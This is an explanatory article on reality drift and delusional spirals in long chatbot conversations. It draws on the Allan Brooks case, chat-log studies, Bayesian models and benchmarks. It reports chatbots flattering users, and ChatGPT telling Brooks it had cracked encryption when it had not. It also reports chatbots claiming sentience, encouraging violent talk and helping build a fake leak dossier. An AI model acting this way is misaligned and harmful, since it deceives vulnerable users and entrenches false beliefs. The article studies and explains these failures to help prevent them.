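# Preventing reality drift in long conversations with AI chatbots

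## What is reality drift, and what does it look like?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, systems that have learned from enormous amounts of text how writing tends to continue. Most people use them for short practical tasks, such as finding a recipe or writing an email, but some talk to them for hours a day over weeks. Since 2025, journalists, clinicians and researchers have described such long conversations in which the user and chatbot came to agree on plainly false claims, for instance that the user had broken modern cryptography or that the chatbot was conscious and needed rescuing.

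Reality drift occurs when the user's beliefs, the chatbot's affirmations or both gradually move away from what outside evidence supports during a conversation. In a mild case, someone finishes an evening's chat with too high an opinion of a business plan. In a severe case, called a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot reinforce a false belief until the user holds it with great confidence. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) describe a deeper change they call existential drift, in which the user's whole sense of what is real and shared with other people shifts, possibly without any particular false belief. They may well be right, but nobody can yet check a user's sense of reality the way a researcher can check a belief or an affirmation against a transcript and outside evidence.

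In reality drift, a wrong answer becomes a premise. Later questions and replies build on it, and after a few hundred messages the problem can no longer be fixed by correcting a single sentence. An isolated factual error, such as the wrong year for a battle, is a smaller problem because it usually doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. Drift can happen even when the model forgets nothing. Models do sometimes lose track of their instructions in a long conversation, but a drifting chatbot may keep perfect track of what came before, and often the problem is that it stays consistent with a story that went wrong early on.

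Psychosis, by contrast, is a clinical state of a person. It can involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, which the American diagnostic manual defines as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Someone can drift far from reality and still give up a false belief when shown good evidence against it, and many people have become psychotic without ever using a chatbot.

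### How a chatbot arrives at a reply

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. That text, called the context, consists of everything the user and the model have written in the conversation, any stored memories, and the system prompt (instructions from the developer that the user normally doesn't see). Training also shapes the reply. But unless the product has a search tool or something similar, the model writes without consulting any outside source. If forty earlier messages treat a theory as a breakthrough, a reply that does the same is a very natural continuation.

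Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, calls chatbots "improv machines" because, like improv actors, they build on whatever has come before. She made the comparison in an August 2025 New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. She said that advice to get some sleep and talk to a friend would be a lame next line in a scene about world-changing mathematics.

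Training also makes chatbots more likely to agree with users. After a model has learned from text, developers usually have people rate its replies, then train it further to produce more of the kinds that were rated highly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not the answers are accurate. A model trained to please raters therefore learns, in part, to agree. This tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the evidence is usually called sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that they complained, and the company withdrew it within days.

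Opening a new chat used to be an easy way to escape the drift, because the model started with an empty context. Cross-chat memory, a feature that is on by default in ChatGPT, carries some information from earlier conversations into new ones, so a fresh chat is, in Toner's words, "actually not fresh". The Times reporters noticed that reports of delusional chats seemed to rise at about the time OpenAI introduced the feature, but this is weak evidence that memory contributed, because the over-flattering update came in the same few months.

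### Three weeks with "Lawrence"

The best documented spiral is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, then 47. He gave the Times his entire ChatGPT history, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) later set out the same events by date. Brooks had used ChatGPT for a few years and had no history of mental illness. He had never finished high school, which he raised himself as a reason for doubt.

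On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation turned to physics, and Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Toner, who reviewed the transcript, says the replies were fairly straightforward and accurate until this point and became flattering afterwards. By 36 messages into the conversation, ChatGPT was crediting him with ideas that leading physicists had barely begun to discuss. Around midnight he asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy," and cited Leonardo da Vinci as an example of what people without formal schooling could do.

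Over the following days, Brooks and the chatbot, which he named Lawrence, developed a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote some real programs to test the theory. When these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened, including cracking industry-standard encryption. Brooks could not read the code well enough to tell. Terence Tao, the UCLA mathematician, reviewed the material for the Times and found none of it persuasive. On 13 May, Brooks asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop and the theory existed only inside their conversation, which was more or less what was happening. ChatGPT answered that it was not role-playing and that he was not hallucinating.

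Brooks thought he had to warn the authorities that encryption was broken. On 15 May he began writing to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and several security experts, using messages that ChatGPT drafted. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT attributed the silence to the seriousness of the findings, and on 17 May it added that surveillance by at least one security agency was "now probable". When Brooks's brother told him that he seemed manic and grandiose, ChatGPT explained at length why the brother was mistaken. By then Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day in the chat, eating little and sleeping badly.

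He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times, and it reassured him every time, according to DT Next. He did doubt the claims, but his checks were weak because he put every question to the system that had produced those claims, with the same transcript as its context.

Brooks was first shaken when no expert wrote back, he recalled in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He had already tried Gemini once, with leading questions, and it had replied that if the theory held up he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new Gemini chat and described the matter neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks relayed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that none of it was real. The conversation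 with ChatGPT had taken about 300 hours, spread over 21 days by the Times's count or 19 by Milton's dates. Brooks had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million.

To test whether Gemini was simply the better product, the Times reporters gave excerpts of the conversation, always fewer than twenty messages, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked for the next reply. Both continued much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the story the excerpt came from. The reporters think Gemini succeeded because it received the whole fantastic story in a first message instead of piece by piece. That seems largely right, but according to Milton's chronology, Gemini had earlier given a more flattering answer, also from outside the long conversation with ChatGPT. The wording of the question evidently mattered too, which affects how far one can rely on an independent opinion. Steven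 Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran the company's own safety classifiers over part of the original conversation and found flattery and agreement nearly throughout.

### Nineteen sets of chat logs

One man's transcript cannot show which parts of his story are typical. The largest study of such transcripts so far is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), for which a mainly Stanford-based group collected the logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, but the longest has 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was mostly GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of Brooks's spiral, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

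There was too much text for anyone to read it all closely, so the team read samples and wrote 28 codes, which are descriptions of things a message might do, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings" or "the user expresses romantic interest". A language model then read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. Scores above a cutoff counted as a match. To check the method, members of the team judged 560 messages themselves without seeing the model's results, and their answers matched the model's 78% of the time.

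Averaged across participants, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. The most common form was plain affirmation, which appeared in 65% of messages. In 37.5% the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21% it presented itself as sentient. More than 45% of user and chatbot messages combined showed signs of delusional content, a broad category that includes mystical themes and claims of chatbot consciousness. Users themselves endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and about half of the logs contained a pseudoscientific theory. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

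The chatbots also handled violent talk badly. Users voiced thoughts of harming others in 82 messages. The chatbots encouraged the user in a third of their replies to these messages and discouraged violence in about a sixth. But only two participants sent five or more such messages, so these fractions are weak evidence about chatbots in general.

Some of the percentages are more reliable than others. Among the randomly drawn messages in the check, the language model found 49 matches and the human majority only 25, which suggests that the model over-counts. The humans agreed with 13 of the 14 matches they reviewed for claims of sentience, but with only 4 of 13 for grand significance. These samples are small, but I would put far more weight on the 21% for sentience than on the 37.5% for grand significance.

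Moore and colleagues also examined which messages went with long conversations. For each code, they compared how many messages followed those that matched it and those that did not, at the same relative point in a conversation. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Claims of sentience and of grand significance also went with longer conversations. At a given fraction of the way through, the number of messages left depends only on the length of the whole conversation, so the finding means that romantic messages tend to appear in longer conversations. It does not show whether romantic messages prolong conversations or long conversations lead to romantic messages.

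Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, studied the order of events in almost the same set of logs. They found that users tended to set off sharp rises in delusional messages, and chatbots kept them going. Their statistical model assumes that each delusional message temporarily makes further ones more likely. It separately estimates the strength and duration of users' effect on chatbots, chatbots' effect on users, and each side's effect on its own later messages. Users' immediate effect on chatbots was by far the strongest (5.68 on the model's log-odds scale, against 1.25 in the other direction), but it halved in about half a turn. The chatbots' effect on users took 0.8 turns to halve, and their effect on their own later messages took 2.5. Added up over whole conversations, this last effect was the largest.

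The analysis shows that one side's messages help to predict the other's, but not that they cause them. A sleepless week or a developing manic episode could increase delusional talk from both the user and the chatbot.

The sample limits what the study can show. Participants came forward because they felt harmed. Many came through the Human Line, a support group that Brooks helped found, so the study is not fully independent of his case. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so its presence in every remaining log reflects how they chose the logs. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't establish how common spirals are or whether 70% sycophancy is unusual. GPT-4o may have flattered everyone at that rate. The logs do establish that publicly available chatbots behaved this way with real people, at great length.

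### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The press usually calls these cases "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis, and the experts who looked at Brooks's case disagreed about his condition. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

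Nielsen and Osler object that the label groups conditions that psychiatrists have good reason to keep apart. A delusion about a chatbot can occur in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a brief psychotic episode, and the treatment depends on the illness, whatever the delusion is about. They also doubt that much here is new, because patients have had delusions about machines since at least 1810, when a man described an "air loom" that was controlling him. Au Yeung and colleagues grant much of this but think chatbots are new in that they help people elaborate their delusions, which radios never did. They also think a recognised category would be useful in practice, because doctors might then ask about chatbot use and researchers could count cases consistently.

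"AI-induced psychosis", a common variant, also asserts a cause, but the clinical evidence for that is hard to interpret. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis who became psychotic in connection with chatbot use. She was also taking a stimulant for attention-deficit disorder and had a 36-hour sleep deficit. The chatbot use, the stimulant and the lack of sleep might each have contributed, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects.

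OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people out of 800 million users. But any group of 800 million includes many people who would be ill anyway, so this estimate does not settle whether chatbots cause psychosis either. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news but never saw one. He thinks chatbots very rarely trigger psychosis in people with no previous illness. More often, he thinks, they worsen an existing condition, help develop a delusion, or are merely what the delusion is about.

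These differences matter for prevention. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The illness would probably develop even without the chatbot. But changing the chatbot might help a patient who was managing well until an all-night chatbot romance kept them from sleeping. The direct test would be to assign people to more and less sycophantic chatbots and see who becomes deluded, but Mehta and colleagues rule this out as unethical. Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play a person.

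### Where one can intervene

A false belief that takes three weeks of someone's life and ruins their professional reputation is worth preventing, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it psychosis. Developers can train the model to hold to the facts even when a user would prefer otherwise. A product can also insert questions about outside evidence into the conversation, although Brooks asked such questions himself more than fifty times and it didn't help. Software or staff could monitor conversations for claims that escalate, as when a remark about pi grows into a threat to the world's banks. Prevention can also address the user's other sources and habits, including whom else they ask, how they word the question, and how many hours a day they spend with one chatbot.

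## Why can agreement lead even a careful user to a false belief?

During his three weeks with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks kept asking whether he was deluded, so carelessness is a poor explanation for what happened to him. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether better reasoning would protect someone in that position. They built a mathematical model of a conversation in which the user reasons perfectly and the chatbot merely tends to agree, then ran it many thousands of times. Some of the simulated users still became almost certain of something false.

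Their simulated user is a set of equations, not a language model playing a person. It follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. The belief has a probability, which changes with each new fact according to how much more likely that fact would be if the belief were true than if it were false. The equations leave out fatigue, loneliness and any effect of flattery. No real person is like this, but if agreement can mislead even this user, a spiral doesn't require stupidity or wishful thinking.

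### One round of the model

The user is unsure about a single yes-or-no question. Chandra and colleagues use the example of whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the model the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says they are dangerous in 30% of such rounds.
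2. The chatbot privately draws some facts that bear on the question (two, in the simulations). They resemble the day's headlines: one might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, the other a child's severe reaction to a flu shot.
3. The chatbot picks one fact and reports it. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports truthfully. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and it may invent a result.
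4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic rather than impartial. The chatbot's rule does not favour the false answer, and it includes no plan to convince the user of anything. If she changes her mind, the chatbot supports her new opinion just as readily.

A catastrophic spiral occurs when the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, even if she later recovers. The threshold stands for the confidence at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination appointment.

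### How twelve facts become near-certainty

In the simulations, each fact points to the truth (vaccines are safe) with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood (vaccines are dangerous) with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these probabilities would be reversed. A fact that points to danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies the user's odds on the falsehood by 1.5. Hearing a fact that points to safety divides those odds by 1.5.

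She starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Once she has heard two more contrary facts than favourable ones, her odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Eleven net contrary facts bring her to 98.9%, and a twelfth takes her past 99%.

Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but may report only true facts. When the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot can support it if at least one of its two facts points to the falsehood. Both point to the truth with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25, so the chatbot reports a fact that points to the falsehood 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would do so 40% of the time. When the user voices the truth, the sycophantic chatbot reports such a fact only if both of its facts point to the falsehood, which happens 16% of the time.

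The next calculation is this reference's own, made with the paper's numbers. Let *b* be the user's belief in the falsehood. She voices the falsehood with probability *b*, so the chance that the next fact she hears is contrary is

0.64*b* + 0.16(1 − *b*) = 0.16 + 0.48*b*.

At a belief of 50% this comes to 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot, so the sycophantic chatbot is no more misleading at the outset. But the chance of a contrary fact grows with the user's belief, and it passes one half when *b* = 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. Above that point, the next fact is more likely to push her further from the truth than to bring her back. Two net contrary facts leave her just below 71%, and a third takes her to 77%. An early run of bad luck, which an impartial source would probably correct, can therefore decide the outcome. Carried through to the end, the same arithmetic gives her about a 15%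 chance of a catastrophic spiral, against less than 1% with an impartial chatbot.

The tipping point also depends on how she talks. If she always said which answer she thought more likely, the tipping point would fall to 50%. The chatbot would have nothing to agree with if she asked her question without revealing a view. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) presents a later mathematical model that also has a critical threshold, beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens the user's initial leaning.

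### Would accuracy or a warning help?

Chandra and colleagues used the model to test two remedies, simulating 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates from 0 to 1. The first remedy forbids the chatbot to invent facts. The second tells the user that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She starts with no idea how often it is, and estimates the rate from its replies while she works out the answer to her question.

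| | Chatbot may invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaware user** | Spirals rise from almost none at a sycophancy rate of 0 to half of all conversations at a rate of 1 | Fewer spirals, but still more as the rate rises |
| **Informed user** | Far fewer spirals; above the impartial level at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining | Fewer than for the unaware user, but rising with the rate and above the impartial level from 0.2 |

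The figure is one half because a chatbot that always invents support for the user's view gives no information about the world. Users gradually become certain of one view or the other, and half end up certain of the wrong one. To separate the effect of agreement from that of false information, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. This chatbot misled unaware users too, but at every rate above zero it did so less often than the sycophantic one.

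Factual accuracy clearly helps the unaware user. If the calculation above is right, it cuts her risk from 50% to roughly 15% with a chatbot that is sycophantic in every reply. It can't remove the risk, because she treats each fact as a random draw from the evidence when the chatbot has selected it. A product that looks everything up and cites real sources could mislead people in the same way.

Selected truths are more dangerous to an informed user than invented claims. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect, and their numbers support this. A chatbot that always invents support will back everything she says. An honest one would back ten statements of the same opinion in a row less than 1% of the time, so she soon becomes suspicious. A chatbot that only selects will back a stated falsehood 64% of the time, and an honest chatbot would back the same statement 60% of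 the time if it were true. She could repeat her opinion for a long while without noticing the difference. She would learn much more by voicing the opposite opinion, because the selecting chatbot would find good support for that too, but she does this less often as she becomes surer of her own.

Chandra and colleagues conclude that awareness campaigns would reduce spirals without eliminating them, which is true in their model but understates how well the informed user does. If she understands the chatbot's strategy correctly, she should be wrong at most about once in every hundred times that she is 99% sure. Since she starts at 50%, her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, cannot exceed 1 in 99. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny risk matters across a billion users, but the model gives no reason to think that warnings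 are useless. It does assume that a warned user will correctly discount what she hears, and real people may not.

*The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) raises a different objection to relying on the user's vigilance. Konigsberg reran the model with an added friend who talks to the user afterwards and treats her as an ordinary honest source. Informed users almost never became deluded, but they affected their friend's beliefs 85 to 95% as much as unaware users did. Konigsberg calls this contagion, which may be too strong a word, because he measures how far the friend's belief ends up from where it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. An informed user who rightly distrusts a very sycophantic chatbot learns little from it, and her belief stays near 50%, so much of the effect on her friend may be missing knowledge rather than a false belief.

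### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that the user hears only what the chatbot tells her. The tipping-point calculation can be extended to include other sources. If the user hears one randomly chosen true fact from elsewhere for each fact from an always-sycophantic but factual chatbot, the tipping point moves from 71% to about 92%. With three outside facts for every two from the chatbot, the tipping point disappears, and she tends back towards the truth however deluded she has become. If the chatbot can invent facts, this takes more than five outside facts for each one from the chatbot. Accuracy therefore looks more valuable here than in the original simulations, because it lets ordinary contact with the world outweigh the chatbot.

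This only works if the user gives outside evidence its proper weight, and ChatGPT kept supplying Brooks with reasons to disregard it.

The model also covers only one yes-or-no question, so it can't represent beliefs that build on one another, as Brooks's did. Its user stays for all 100 rounds, whereas conversations in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected averaged about 82 messages, or 41 rounds. Since twelve net contrary facts take at least twelve rounds, the danger the model describes arises in long conversations, or in many short ones linked by cross-chat memory.

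Nobody knows what sycophancy rate would describe a real chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest roughly 50 to 70%, based on a study by Fanous and colleagues of how models answer medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite the same study but note that the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. This lower number may fit Chandra and colleagues' definition of sycophancy better, because that definition requires a disregard for the truth. The rate would also vary with the subject and the product. But even a chatbot with a 10% rate produced significantly more spirals among unaware users than an impartial one did.

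The model is also too optimistic because its chatbot has no memory and responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced. Real chatbots build on their own earlier replies too, which Mehta and colleagues found to be the strongest influence keeping delusional talk going in the logs of harmed users. They estimate that in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot's own earlier statements raised the odds of endorsing a delusion at least sevenfold. This influence tended to stay high for 17 of the chatbot's messages, whereas the user's influence on the chatbot faded after about four. A real chatbot might therefore resist a user who began to doubt, but the one in Chandra and colleagues' model would start agreeing with her.

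Mehta and colleagues also used the logs to test whether influence runs in both directions. They fitted a second version of their statistical model in which users affected chatbots but not the reverse, as one would expect if the chatbots were only echoing an illness. It fitted the logs much worse than the two-way version (p < 0.001). This supports the feedback loop central to Chandra and colleagues' account, but it can't rule out a common outside cause. The labels may also exaggerate the pattern, because the language model that labelled each message also received the three before it. A delusional message from one side may therefore have made the other side's reply look more delusional than it was.

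### Experiments on certainty

Several groups have run short experiments on whether an agreeable chatbot makes people surer of themselves. Batista and Griffiths ran the one closest to the mathematical model. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to work out what it was. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then received three more numbers from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The rule was that all the numbers were even. People often guess something narrower, such as "increases by two", and if the chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, that appears to confirm the guess.

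With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points. When the chatbot ignored the guess and gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, so the difference in confidence is less certain than the difference in discovery. The ordinary chatbot's examples were valid, but they misled participants because they fit their guesses, much as selected truths mislead Chandra and colleagues' user. Open flattery seems to have mattered less. When Batista and Griffiths told the chatbot to praise participants, 11.8% found the rule, about twice as many as with the ordinary chatbot. However, a number puzzle has no emotional stakes, and this kind is well known for favoring people who look for counterexamples.

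Experiments on politics also suggest that the selection of facts matters. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 Americans talked briefly with chatbots about subjects such as gun control and immigration. Chatbots instructed to agree made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots instructed to challenge them did the opposite. The third experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, separated two parts of agreement. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others validated or disagreed with the participant without giving any facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in certainty, and validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Toning down the compliments alone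 would therefore leave most of the effect on belief in place.

Agreement has a similar effect in personal quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot left people about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right. In a related experiment with imagined conflicts, a warm tone and a machine-like tone had much the same effect.

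All of these results depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a more critical one, which shows that sycophancy matters but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that didn't use one. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of thirty, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision.

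The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their first leanings, and their choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. It also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to drive choices further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the moderating effect shrank, but choices were still no further apart than those of people who had not used a chatbot.

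This is the best evidence against applying the mathematical model to everyday advice. A likely reason for the difference is that the model's chatbot reports one fact per round and hides the other, whereas a real reply may contain half a dozen considerations. Conlon and Schwardmann found that nearly two in five arguments went against the user, and some of those would have been new to the user. If the model's chatbot had to report both facts each round, it could not mislead by choosing between them. But the participants only leaned toward one answer to a question the experimenters had just given them, and they were not hundreds of messages into a theory of their own. The result is weak evidence about someone in Brooks's position, whose chatbot had almost stopped offering objections.

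A smaller experiment falls in between. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with versions of one chatbot that ranged from objective to extremely sycophantic. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version and an average of fewer than four exchanges per conversation, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. The confidence result fits the idea that ordinary chatbots give people fewer occasions to doubt their views, but its statistical significance became borderline once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

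In a direct trial with real people, warnings did much less than the mathematical model would suggest. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and others saw a banner throughout the chat. The mildest banner only identified the chatbot as AI and had no detectable effect. A stronger one added that the chatbot might validate users even when they were wrong, and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

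Both stronger banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably made people less sure they had been in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. The estimated reductions in how sure people were of being right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with margins of error running from no reduction to about 0.2, so a small benefit is still possible.

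The informed user in the mathematical model gives each reply less weight as evidence as its suspicion grows. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study became more suspicious but went on believing much the same things. One explanation the researchers offer is that the warning banners didn't make people feel less understood or cared for, and sycophancy may work partly through those feelings. Another is that people accept that a general warning applies to other users but doubt that it applies to them.

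## Do models become less reliable as a conversation grows?

The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model is as sycophantic in round 100 as in round 1. A real chatbot's sycophancy may change during a conversation, because each reply depends on everything already in the context. Several groups have tested models on long delusional conversations, and their results conflict. The longer history made some models much worse and others more careful. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the chatbot messages in the Stanford group's logs, got worse in one study and seemed to improve in another.

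### How a false premise settles in

Language models readily pick up patterns from their context, an ability known as in-context learning. For example, a chatbot can copy a user's preferred format after seeing two examples. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *"AI Psychosis" in Context* that models pick up delusions the same way. Each reply that treats "glitches" in reality as real becomes another example for the next reply to follow. A model also can't easily tell when mistaken replies in its context came from somebody else. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models a conversation that another chatbot had written, and nothing in the format distinguished its replies from their own.

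Often the model neither endorses nor questions the false claim but replies as if it were true, which is called premise acceptance. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) gives an example from a test with a simulated user who was suspicious of vaccines. ChatGPT-4o discussed cold storage and ways to track the labels on vials, then offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo, "just as a thought experiment". Once the memo was written, ChatGPT said it read like a real internal leak and suggested adding it to a case file for the user's mother, perhaps with a fake official denial. Vaccines do need cold storage and there is nothing wrong with writing fiction, but together these replies gave the simulated user a dossier on a scandal for which there was no evidence.

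Good advice can rest on a false premise. In one of Nicholls and colleagues' tests, a user who believed he lived in a computer simulation wanted to stop taking his mood stabilisers. Gemini 3 Pro urged him to keep taking them, saying that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches. A check for dangerous medical advice would pass this reply. But his reason for taking the pills would then depend on his delusion, so he could stop as soon as he decided that they dulled his view of the simulation. A check for flattery would probably miss such replies too, since several of the most damaging ones in the study contained no praise.

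### Replaying real conversations

The early tests used invented users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced Psychosis-Bench, which sends a model 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each. A model judge (a language model that scores replies against written criteria) rates how much each reply confirms delusions, helps with harmful plans, and tries to keep the user safe. All eight models tested did badly when a user described a planned cult-like group as a commune or retreat.

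A fixed script can't react to what the model says. Spiral-Bench, built by the independent researcher Sam Paech, avoids this by having a second language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting "seeker" for 20 turns. It uses 30 opening messages, and GPT-5 judges the replies for nine behaviours. However, Kimi K2 is instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking, so its behaviour is not evidence of how easily a person would be led.

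*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts instead. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 of the 19 users in the Stanford group's collection, and tested 16 newer and older models on them. At each user message, the model read the real conversation up to that point and wrote a reply. The researchers scored the reply and then discarded it, so the next test again used what the original chatbot had said.

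GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours in five groups: sycophancy, delusional content, relationship talk (such as professing love), helping with harm, and discouraging harm. Each score is the percentage of replies that show the behaviour, in stretches of conversation chosen because the original chatbot had shown it. The table gives scores for three of the 16 behaviours.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
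|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

Every model endorsed delusions less often than the original chatbots, but this comparison overstates the newer models' improvement because the researchers had picked out the original chatbots' worst moments. GPT-4o itself did far better when it answered the same messages again. Measured from that fairer starting point, the rate still fell sharply, from 36.7% for GPT-4o to 1.2% for GPT-5.4. Other measures matter too, since Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, seldom endorsed a delusion but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

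Neither newer nor larger models were consistently better. Across OpenAI's models, the share of replies with delusional content rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Mini had less delusional content than both the larger and smaller versions, and Claude Opus 4.7 engaged in relationship talk about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%).

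Having GPT-5.4 do more written reasoning before it replied lowered its delusional score by only 2.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. An example from a larger Qwen model suggests one way reasoning can fail. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". The model reasoned that it should not claim sentience in a scientific sense, but that within the story it was alive through her love. It then replied in character as her beloved.

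### What several hundred more messages did

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length only on GPT-5.4, by restoring up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. In stretches where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the earlier messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

That is a worrying change in a model that did comparatively well, but the exact figures are uncertain. The self-harm test uses 40 stretches of conversation from six people. The second figure includes only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages, so the two percentages describe somewhat different sets of conversations. The score also covers every reply in a stretch, including some to messages that may not have called for a warning. Even at 41.1%, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm about twice as often as GPT-4o did with the short history.

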